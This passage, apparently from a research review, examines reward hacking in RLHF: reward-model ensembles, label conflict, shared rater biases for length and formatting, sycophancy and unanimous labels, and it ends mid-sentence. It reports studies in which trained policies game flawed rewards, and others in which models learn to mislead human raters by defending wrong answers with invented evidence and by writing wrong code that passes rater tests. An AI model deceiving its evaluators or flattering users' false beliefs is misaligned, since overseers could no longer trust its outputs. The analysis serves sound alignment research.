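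An ensemble can exploit differences between reward models, since an output that one model overrates may get a low score from the others. When best-of-n summaries were scored by a larger T5 reward model, those selected with a single reward model beat the starting policy's on an average of 85.3 percent of prompts. The figure was 87.3 percent for an ensemble of five models that shared a pretraining seed and 90 percent for an ensemble of five with different pretraining seeds. Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the training objective improved. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. Evaluation with PaLM-2, a language model not trained on the preference data, revealed more hacking than evaluation with the larger T5 model.

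Ensembles did not stop every hack. On the assistant task, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the data contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies did. Summaries doubled in length, though raters had preferred only slightly longer ones. All members of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, because their members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Shared errors may also come from a bias common to the raters.

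If a reward model fails because the policy's outputs have drifted away from the labelled data, updating the reward model during training should help. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this without new human labels in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. They fed the policy's hidden states, its internal activations for each output, into the reward model's scoring layers. After each policy update, they retrained only those layers, treating the highest-scoring output for each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

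They tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge. The length-adjusted win rate was 28.4 percent with a fixed reward model and 34.5 percent with the new method. Retraining the scoring layer without hidden states gave 31.0 percent, and adding hidden states without retraining gave 24.4 percent. The full gain therefore depended on both the policy's hidden states and repeated retraining.

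These results fit the view that policies exploit unfamiliar outputs, but the policy may instead have improved because the reward model got better at scoring familiar ones. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set rose from 72.3 to 78.6 percent. Some of the policy's gain also came from a training term that widened the score differences within each group of outputs, since the win rate without it was 32.3 percent.

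### Whether distance predicts harm

An answer better than any in the training data is also unlike that data, so distance alone cannot distinguish hacking from improvement. Huang and colleagues' policies moved further from the reference model than ordinarily trained policies and still performed better. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, and a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward.

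*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that stayed accurate as the policy changed. The reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy was an AI judge's estimated probability that each answer was correct. An answer key that the judge never saw supplied the gold reward for all 25,600 answers in each run. Average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy for all 100 steps, with no sign of hacking. However, the test was fairly mild. In 57 percent of the groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, so the policy could learn almost nothing from the reward in those groups. Questions with an answer key may also offer fewer ways to cheat than open-ended writing.

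Luo and colleagues studied a hack that the policy already produced before optimization. They trained a simulated robot to open a middle drawer, using scores from Robometer, a reward model that compares camera images with an instruction. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1 percent. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. Policies trained on rewards that did not increase these failures ended about as far from the initial policy, measured by KL divergence, as the policy trained with Robometer.

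The scores predicted the harm better than distance did. Before training, successes averaged a Robometer score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while all attempts averaged 0.32. Under the exponential formula for the best policy at a given λ, light optimization makes a kind of outcome more common if its average score exceeds that of the attempts it can replace. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both met this condition, so both became more common, replacing attempts that achieved little.

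Luo and colleagues applied the same rule to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube. They predicted that training would increase wrong-cube stacks in one of three arrangements. Such stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent of attempts in that arrangement and fell from 18 percent to zero in the other two. The rule requires only scores and outcomes from the initial policy's attempts.

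These experiments distinguish between an output's distance from the initial policy's behaviour and its distance from the reward model's training data, which discussions of unfamiliar outputs often treat as the same. The wrong-drawer attempts were close to the initial policy's behaviour, but Robometer's training data may have covered them poorly. Robometer identified the type of task but not the drawer named in the instruction, and Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples of a robot performing the right action on the wrong object. In terms of the linear theory, the comparisons may have varied too little in which object the robot moved. Label conflict is an unlikely cause, since people would rarely disagree about which drawer the robot had opened.

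Zhu and colleagues' theory replaces plain distance with a measure that depends on direction. Let φ be the features of a new output and v₀ those of a typical labelled one. The uncertainty about the difference in their scores is proportional to

√((φ − v₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v₀)).

Suppose one output lies 5 units away in a direction where the mean squared difference between compared outputs was 1, and another lies 1 unit away in a direction where it was 0.01. The uncertainty measure is 5 for the first output and 10 for the second. A policy can therefore improve by moving far in well-covered directions, while even a small step in a poorly covered one exposes it to error. High uncertainty doesn't mean that a score is too high, since an unfamiliar output may be underrated, but optimization makes overrated outputs more common.

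Conflicting labels can increase the errors that poor coverage causes. Halving raters' reliability leaves each label with about a quarter of the information, which roughly doubles the typical error in each fitted weight. An error of 0.01 in a well-covered direction becomes 0.02, while an error of 0.5 in a poorly covered one becomes 1. Unreliable labels would therefore add the most error on kinds of output that raters had seldom compared.

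Open-ended prompts may have both problems, because they divide raters and give the policy more room to write something new. To separate the two causes, a researcher could compare contested and uncontested prompts whose optimized outputs are equally well covered by the labelled data. If the contested prompts still showed larger gaps between proxy and gold gains, coverage alone could not explain the difference.

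## The view that policies exploit errors raters share

If most raters make the same mistake, a reward model can learn to reward the wrong thing even when its training labels never conflict and cover outputs much like those the policy writes. For example, if raters favour confident answers even when those are wrong, a policy that learns to sound certain earns more reward without becoming more accurate.

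The Bradley-Terry formula shows why the votes give no warning. Let m be the true difference in quality between two outputs and b a bias that all raters share. Then

P(first output preferred) = logistic(m + b).

If the first output is worse by one unit (m = −1) and the bias favors it by 4 units (b = 4), about 95 percent of raters choose it. The same proportion would choose an output that was 3 units better if there were no bias. Adding raters makes the estimate of m + b more precise but does not reduce b.

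Most of the usual safeguards fail when raters make the same errors. A filter that discards unusual labels will keep the mistaken labels, because they match the labels of similar examples. The members of an ensemble all learn the error from the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues show a wordy reply that every member scored highly even though it did not answer the user. New labels on the policy's latest outputs would repeat the error unless they came from people who don't make it.

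### Raters who accept more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a policy trained on a stand-in for human approval also fools real people. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used two 7-billion-parameter language models, both long superseded. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Several people with no time limit had established the right answer. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs, which counted as correct if they passed all of a problem's unit tests (34 on average).

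Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests. In a pilot study, raters had written only 2.4 simple tests per program.

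The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

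| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgments, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed, but a developer who used these raters' approval as the gold reward would have recorded an improvement in all three cases.

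Carelessness does not explain the results. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the initial model's, and between 71 and 90 percent of raters, depending on the setting, made more mistakes on the trained model's output. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness instead, it gave more right answers, and its wrong answers misled raters far less often.

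After training on the flawed rewards, the model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more plausible evidence for them. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. One of these passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests, while the initial model's attempt passed 58.3 percent but had an easily found error.

This is the strongest evidence for the view, because the people who were fooled had not supplied the training labels. If the policy had only found outputs the reward model overrated because it was extrapolating, these new readers should have noticed that the answers were bad.

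However, the time limit made the task unusually hard. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes roughly 15 minutes to read in full, and the raters had three minutes. Even before the model was trained, they misjudged more than 40 percent of its answers, while random guessing would have misjudged about half. But guessing cannot produce the 58.5 percent error rate seen after training, so the trained model's arguments must have led raters towards wrong answers. The programming reward used no human labels. It imitated a checking habit the raters shared, so that experiment shows what a policy does once a reward contains such a habit, but not whether a reward model would learn the habit from labels.

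The false-positive rates also don't establish that raters agreed. A rate of 65 percent could mean that all raters approved the same 65 percent of wrong answers, or that 65 percent of raters approved each wrong answer. In the second case, two raters would disagree about a wrong answer 45 percent of the time. For programs, Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.63 between raters. If raters approved half the programs, two raters would disagree about 18.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if their judgments were unrelated. But the correlation may come partly from programs that raters judged correctly.

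### Length and format

Over-long answers are the usual example of a shared error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer them by comparing human and reward-model judgments of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. All four reward models had learned from the same public preference dataset.

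The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1 percent of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7 percent. They preferred the version with technical jargon in 47.5 percent of pairs, compared with 20.9 percent for people. The reward models also chose vague answers, which touched on many points without explaining any, about 61 percent of the time, far more often than people did. For lists, they chose the more structured version in 89.5 percent of pairs, about as often as people did.

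These raters did not share the reward models' preferences on length, jargon and vagueness. The reward models may have generalized wrongly from correct labels, as in the earlier example where extra length always came with extra facts. The reward models did follow the raters in preferring lists, but that preference is an error only if lists make the answers worse, and many readers find lists easier to use.

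Such comparisons can exaggerate how far a reward model departs from people, because they measure how often one version wins but not by how much. If 60 percent of people prefer the list in every pair, a reward model that has learned this exactly scores the list about 0.4 higher, so the list wins every time. The gap between 60 and 100 percent then involves no error. This does not explain the result for length, where most people preferred one version and the reward models usually scored the other higher.

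People voting on unedited answers tend to choose longer ones with more formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Bold text appeared in 7.6 percent of preferred answers and 4.5 percent of rejected ones, and lists appeared in 38.8 and 31.7 percent, respectively. The raw counts do not show whether voters prefer formatting itself or whether better answers happen to contain more of it.

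A reward model can learn such a bias from very few labels if they all favour the same feature. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every answer containing a list from a dataset of 71,600 pairs, then added about 500 pairs in which the answer with a list was always preferred. The reward model's preference for lists rose from 51 to 77.5 percent. The same number of pairs favouring bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5 to 88 percent. Policies trained with reward models biased in this way used more of the favoured formatting.

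The researchers had first removed all other examples of the feature, so no label contradicted the added ones. Real data contain many contrary votes. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects 1,000 pairs from a larger set of Chatbot Arena votes. In each pair, people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting.

People also sometimes want longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled a reward model's failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. It also describes policies whose answers grew longer under rubric rewards. Those rubrics put 90.2 percent of the weight on criteria that an answer meets by including something, and longer answers met more of them. Growing length is therefore poor evidence of rater error, since it can occur when no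 rater has compared outputs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced some of the biases without new human labels. They had a language model add the unwanted feature to rejected answers, then trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen answers over these altered ones. The reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length, which is well within the margin of error. It rose slightly for structure and flattery, which the reward models had not overvalued before this training. The method requires a developer to know which features people dislike, so it will miss any mistake the developer shares with the raters.

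### Flattery and false beliefs

A sycophantic model endorses what the user believes even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace this behaviour from the votes to the policy. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they pair answers that agree with the user with answers that correct the mistake. If p is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in a pair, the bias for that prompt is

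B = average of log(p / (1 − p)) over all such pairs.

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences, agreeing gets a higher average reward than correcting if and only if B is positive. When B is positive, weak optimization against that reward makes agreement more common.

In the simplest case, all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another. The best policy under a KL penalty then multiplies the starting policy's odds of agreeing by exp(score difference / λ). Suppose the starting policy agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time and 73 percent of raters prefer the agreeing answer, which makes the score difference 1. With λ = 0.5, the trained policy agrees 65 percent of the time. If the starting policy never agreed with the false belief, the trained policy would never agree with it either.

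Because B uses a logarithm, near-unanimous pairs have a large influence on it. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, and 1 percent prefer it in the tenth. Agreement then wins most of the comparisons and 54 percent of all votes, but B is about −0.09, so the average reward is higher for correction. Likewise, one pair in which nearly all raters make the same mistake can outweigh nine in which a small majority prefers the true answer.

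Shapira and colleagues measured the difference between the scores public reward models gave to sycophantic and corrective answers. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The score difference predicted the effect of optimization: as n grew, best-of-n selection from a separate policy chose more sycophantic answers on those prompts and fewer on the remaining majority.

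These experiments begin with the reward models, so they do not show that raters caused the bias or how much the raters agreed with each other. To connect the bias to raters, Shapira and colleagues rely on an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also takes this result as evidence that human judgments contribute to sycophancy.

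Bharadwaj and colleagues found little sign of such a preference. Their raters and the reward models each chose the more flattering answer about half the time, while commercial language models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time. However, the flattery in this test was deliberately mild and concerned opinions that the raters had not themselves expressed.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not yet tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person may hold the false belief. Chatbot Arena collects votes this way, with users judging the answers to their own prompts. If only the user votes on a prompt, no second rater can disagree, so label conflict cannot be measured.

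### Why unanimous labels carry so much weight

The best-fitting margin for a pair is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer the first output. It is 2.2 when 90 percent prefer it, 4.6 when 99 percent do and 9.2 when 99.99 percent do. When all raters agree, no finite margin fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, question the step of replacing preferences between pairs with scores for single outputs. Unanimous pairs show one of its costs. Under the usual objective, the best policy satisfies

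odds of first output over second = reference odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/λ).

With λ = 1 and p = 0.99, training multiplies the odds by 99. As p approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit for any λ. In the limit, the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy near its starting point on that pair, and the best policy never produces the rejected output.

The argument applies most directly to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarizes the claim as DPO overfitting unanimous or nearly unanimous preferences, which weakens the effect of the KL term. A separate reward model reduces the problem. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports Azar and colleagues' observation that removing the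 reward model also removes an important source of regularization. A network trained for only one or two passes over the data produces finite scores, but no opposing label limits the margin on unanimous pairs, so its size depends on details such as the length of training.

Azar and colleagues propose an alternative that maximizes the probability of winning a comparison rather than its log-odds. Raising that probability from 99 to 99.99 percent adds less than 0.01 to the new objective but 4.6 to the Bradley-Terry margin. The penalty therefore still constrains the policy when raters agree. But *Preference as Reward* objects that the method controls only the relative probability of the two labelled outputs and can still let the policy drift on outputs that nobody labelled.

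The unanimous-label argument supports the shared-error view less than it may seem to. When developers keep only one label per pair, contested and agreed pairs differ in training only because the network also learns from similar pairs, whose labels conflict more often when the question is contested. Large margins also do no harm where raters are right, since a policy should, for example, learn firmly not to answer in gibberish.

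Sampling error makes the difference between split and unanimous pairs more precise. The standard error of a proportion estimated from n votes is √(p(1 − p)/n), and near p the log-odds change 1/(p(1 − p)) times as fast as the proportion. The standard error of the estimated margin is therefore approximately

1 / √(n p(1 − p)).

With 100 votes, the standard error of the estimated margin is 0.20 at p = 0.5 and 1.0 at p = 0.99. When raters are evenly split, the true margin is zero, and chance decides which output appears better. If 55 percent of all raters prefer one output, most raters in a sample of 100 will still prefer the other about 16 percent of the time. At p = 0.99, the margin is 4.6 standard errors from zero, so its direction is hardly in doubt, but its size is poorly known. The 100 votes will be unanimous 37 percent of the time, which makes the best-fitting margin infinite.

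The direction of a preference is thus least certain for split pairs, while its size is least certain for unanimous pairs. Errors in size can affect a policy more. With λ = 1, a margin one standard error above or below 4.6 multiplies the odds by 270 or 37, while a margin one standard error from an even split multiplies them by only 1.22 or 0.82. If the raters share a mistake, the direction is also wrong, and a cautious developer who subtracts one standard error from the margin would still have 3.6 in favour of the worse output.

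### Shared errors that still divide raters

A shared error produces agreement only if it is much larger than the difference in quality. Suppose all raters have a bias of 1 towards longer answers. If the longer answer is worse by exactly 1, the two cancel and the votes split evenly. If it is worse by less than 1, the majority picks it, but between 27 and 50 percent of raters vote against it. A developer looking for label conflict would find all of these mistakes. A bias of 4 would hide many of them, since only 5 percent of raters would then vote against a longer answer that is worse by 1. People also differ in how much they like long answers, which divides the votes further.

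The rates of agreement between raters that Bharadwaj and colleagues report give some idea of which case is more realistic. They left out pairs without a majority and counted a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so we can calculate the number of unanimous pairs from their averages.

| Feature | Pairs with a majority | Unanimous pairs | Share unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 89 | 14 | 16% |
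| Flattery | 85 | 19 | 22% |
| Jargon | 91 | 29 | 32% |
| Structure | 95 | 40 | 42% |
| Vagueness | 98 | 56 | 57% |

Three people tossing coins would all get the same result 25 percent of the time. Raters were unanimous slightly less often than that on length and flattery, the two standard examples of shared error. Raters could also declare a tie, so some of the two-to-one votes may include a rater who saw no difference. Even so, these figures do not show a firm preference shared by all raters. Lists come closer, with a clear majority in favour and unanimous votes on 42 percent of pairs.

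The reward models differed from the human majority most often on vagueness and jargon, in more than half of the pairs. People agreed with each other most about vagueness, and the majority generally preferred the specific answer, so neither conflicting labels nor a mistake shared by these raters explains the models' failure on that feature. However, three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, and they may dislike vague answers more consistently than the people who labelled the reward models' training data.

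## Whether reward models are less accurate where raters disagree

If policies exploit contested labels, reward models should make larger errors on pairs where raters disagree than on pairs where they agree. Lower accuracy on the disputed pairs is not enough to show this, because even a reward model that had learned everyone's preferences exactly would match fewer labels there. A better test is whether the difference between the model's scores for the two responses shrinks as the votes approach an even split.

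### How often labels conflict

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the difference between a rater's two scores served as that rater's preference. Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging if raters preferred different responses, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

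They also report a weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between two raters' labels) / (the same for labels paired at random).

Agreement between raters was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. For MultiPref, the squared difference between two raters' labels on the same response pair was therefore, on average, about 73 percent of that between two labels picked at random.

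Conflict rates are hard to compare between datasets because larger panels split more often. If nine people in ten prefer the same response, two raters disagree 18 percent of the time, but a panel of five splits 41 percent of the time. Rates of agreement between two judgments avoid this problem. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites about 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and 72.6 percent among OpenAI's labellers. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou et al., 2024) reports that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70 percent of the time, and AI annotators about 64 percent.

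Zhang and colleagues studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
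| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from rater error. But they inferred the causes by reading the pairs afterwards. Two responses nearly always differ in length or layout, so someone trying to explain a disagreement will usually find a reason, even if a vote was careless. The last category covers mistakes in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently, but no category covers inattentive raters. When three of the researchers assigned causes to new pairs, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

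### Asking the same person twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. This suggests that some conflict between raters comes from people who would also disagree with themselves, though with so few comparisons the standard error is at least 5 points. Judgments of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested reward models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better". HelpSteer2's original release also left out pairs with high disagreement. Benchmarks built this way can't show how reward models perform on contested pairs.

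Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels record no preference. They searched two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale for cases where the same annotator had rated very similar items, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. The ratings were inconsistent in 20 percent of these cases in PRISM, where people rate model responses, and in 36 percent in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is.

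One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone with no opinion to report. They classify 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical items as non-attitudes and another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. In one of these 14 cases, a person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive. The 44 cases include only ratings that changed by at least 15 points, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in preference data.

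Unstable ratings may also be biased. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of the relationship between consistency and harm ratings could be an artifact, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

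Repeating questions also fails to reveal one source of conflict. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can answer consistently and still disagree with the other. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend clearer instructions in this case, since the two raters are judging different things.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement among raters, whatever its cause, limits how many labels a reward model can match. If 60 percent of raters prefer response A to response B, a model that ranks A higher matches 60 percent of individual labels on that pair, and no model can do better. Using the majority vote of a small panel as the label raises this limit only slightly, to about 65 percent with three raters and 68 percent with five.

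The rate at which two raters agree gives bounds on the ceiling for a whole dataset. Let p be the share of raters who prefer the more popular response in a pair. Two independent raters agree on that pair with probability p² + (1 − p)², while the best possible model matches a share p of the labels. If a is the average agreement over all pairs, then

a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

The ceiling equals the lower bound if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and the upper bound if p is the same for every pair. OpenAI's labellers agreed 72.6 percent of the time, which puts the best possible accuracy between 73 and 84 percent. A reward model with 70 percent accuracy on such data could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points below the ceiling.

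In Zhang and colleagues' tests, most reward models matched between 64 and 68 percent of votes. These figures combine pairs on which raters split with pairs on which they agreed, but a rough calculation suggests that the models also erred on pairs where raters did not split. If the best model on MultiPref, at 66.4 percent, had done no better than chance on the 39 percent of pairs where raters split, it would have matched about 77 percent of votes on the rest. Some of the remaining pairs were near ties, but they seem unlikely to account for all the votes the model missed there.

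Reward models can also fail when labels never conflict. Yan and colleagues built a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where each prompt had one correct response. A perfect annotator compared the correct response with two random wrong ones, so the labels didn't cover the other five. The resulting reward model still deviated far from the true reward, and so did the policy trained on it. They attribute this to limited coverage and disturbances in training.

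Accuracy also does not measure the size of the margin. Suppose again that 60 percent of raters prefer A. One reward model gives A a 60 percent chance of winning and another gives it 95 percent. Both have the same accuracy on this pair, but the margin is 0.4 in the first model and 2.9 in the second. The first model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the shares of votes, while the second is overconfident.

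### Accuracy and strength of preference

Most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so researchers often use the strength of a preference as a stand-in for agreement among raters. Wang, Zheng and colleagues estimated preference strength with reward models. They trained ten on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, differing only in the order of the training data, and averaged their margins for each pair. A positive margin meant that a model favoured the response labelled as preferred. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though the models had been trained on those labels.

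To check the human labels, Wang, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a separate set of pairs. GPT-4's label matched the human label 95.6 percent of the time where the margin was highest, 54.4 percent where it was near zero, and only 16.4 percent where it was most negative. Many of the reward models' apparent errors may therefore have been labeling mistakes. In one example, the human label ranked "That's a tough one" above a paragraph of advice on how to study for a test. However, GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, such as a preference for longer answers, in which case its labels would make the models look more accurate than they were.

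Pairs with margins near zero contributed little to training. When the researchers sorted the data by margin and trained a separate reward model on each tenth, the models trained on the third and fourth tenths from the bottom were right about half the time. One pair in this range, with an average margin of 0.003 across the ten models, consisted of two clarifying questions about a running routine, "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

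The models also gave similar margins on this pair. Across the dataset, their margins differed most from one another on pairs where their scores strongly favored or strongly contradicted the human label. Disagreement within an ensemble is therefore a poor guide to which pairs are close, at least on data the models were trained on.

Other developers ask raters directly how strong their preferences are. Llama 2, released in 2023, used these answers in training, as Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. Its developers changed the loss for each pair to

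−log logistic(r_preferred − r_rejected − m),

with settings for m such as 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A larger m pushes the reward model towards a larger margin. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these numbers by hand, without a model of how people grade their preferences.

Their own method trains the scores together with thresholds that divide the margins into seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The probability that a rater chooses level k or lower is logistic(ζ_k − margin), where ζ_k is the threshold above level k. On 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs, the method predicted the exact level 29.7 percent of the time and came within one level 72.5 percent of the time. The best alternative, which fitted thresholds to an existing reward model, came within one level 48.7 percent of the time. Ordinary scores thus contain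 some information about the strength of a preference, but training on graded labels adds much more.

Afsharrad and colleagues also compared errors on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average margin of 3.8. Their model ranked 282 wrongly, by an average of 0.5. They take the smaller margin as a sign that their model errs on ambiguous pairs. But two reward models can express the same preferences on different scales, and their method favours small scores because it penalizes large thresholds. The comparison of margins would be more convincing if they had divided each error by the model's typical margin. The fall in the number of errors does not depend on the scale.

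### Whether margins shrink on split pairs

Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether reward models respond to disagreement. They trained models on each dataset, using either the majority label or every vote, and tested them on 500 other pairs. They also tested two large public reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, on MultiPref.

The models gave split pairs margins similar to those of agreed pairs. One model was trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores, and its predictions for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they split and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. Its margin on split pairs was about three quarters of its margin on agreed pairs. The margin rose to 1.34 on pairs where each response had a rater who significantly preferred it, although a well-calibrated model should give especially small margins there.

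Training on every vote should in principle correct this, but it made the Bradley-Terry model less confident about everything. On MultiPref, the average probability it gave its favoured response fell from 79 to 67 percent on agreed pairs and from 66 to 58 percent on ties. The model has to predict from the text alone how people will vote on a new pair, and this training did not make it better at identifying pairs that would divide them.

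Zhang and colleagues measured that ability with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen split pair, meaning one with strong preferences on both sides, has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair that isn't split. A value of 0.5 means that small margins identify split pairs no better than chance. Distributional models, described below, use a signal other than the margin.

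| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority label | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Score regression, majority label | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Score regression, every vote | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
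| Distributional, mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distributional, five score levels | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

If 11 to 15 percent of the 500 test pairs had strong preferences on both sides, as in the full datasets, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.04. Most of the ordinary models' AUROCs are then indistinguishable from chance. Nemotron's is clearly below chance, so it tended to give strongly contested pairs larger margins than other pairs.

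These results seem to conflict with Wang, Zheng and colleagues' finding that labels were unreliable where margins were small. But small margins may identify near ties, such as the two questions about running, and miss contested pairs, such as the 53-word and 356-word answers about gold and silver necklaces. The necklace answers are easy to tell apart, and a reward model that has learned to favour length will give them a large margin. The earlier calculation about selection among near ties therefore applies to fewer contested prompts than the conflict rate suggests.

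### Teaching reward models about disagreement

A model that gives each response a single score has no way to distinguish a tie from an even split, since the right margin is zero for both. Zhang and colleagues' distributional model instead predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the rewards that different people would give a response. A person's preference between A and B then follows a normal distribution with

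mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

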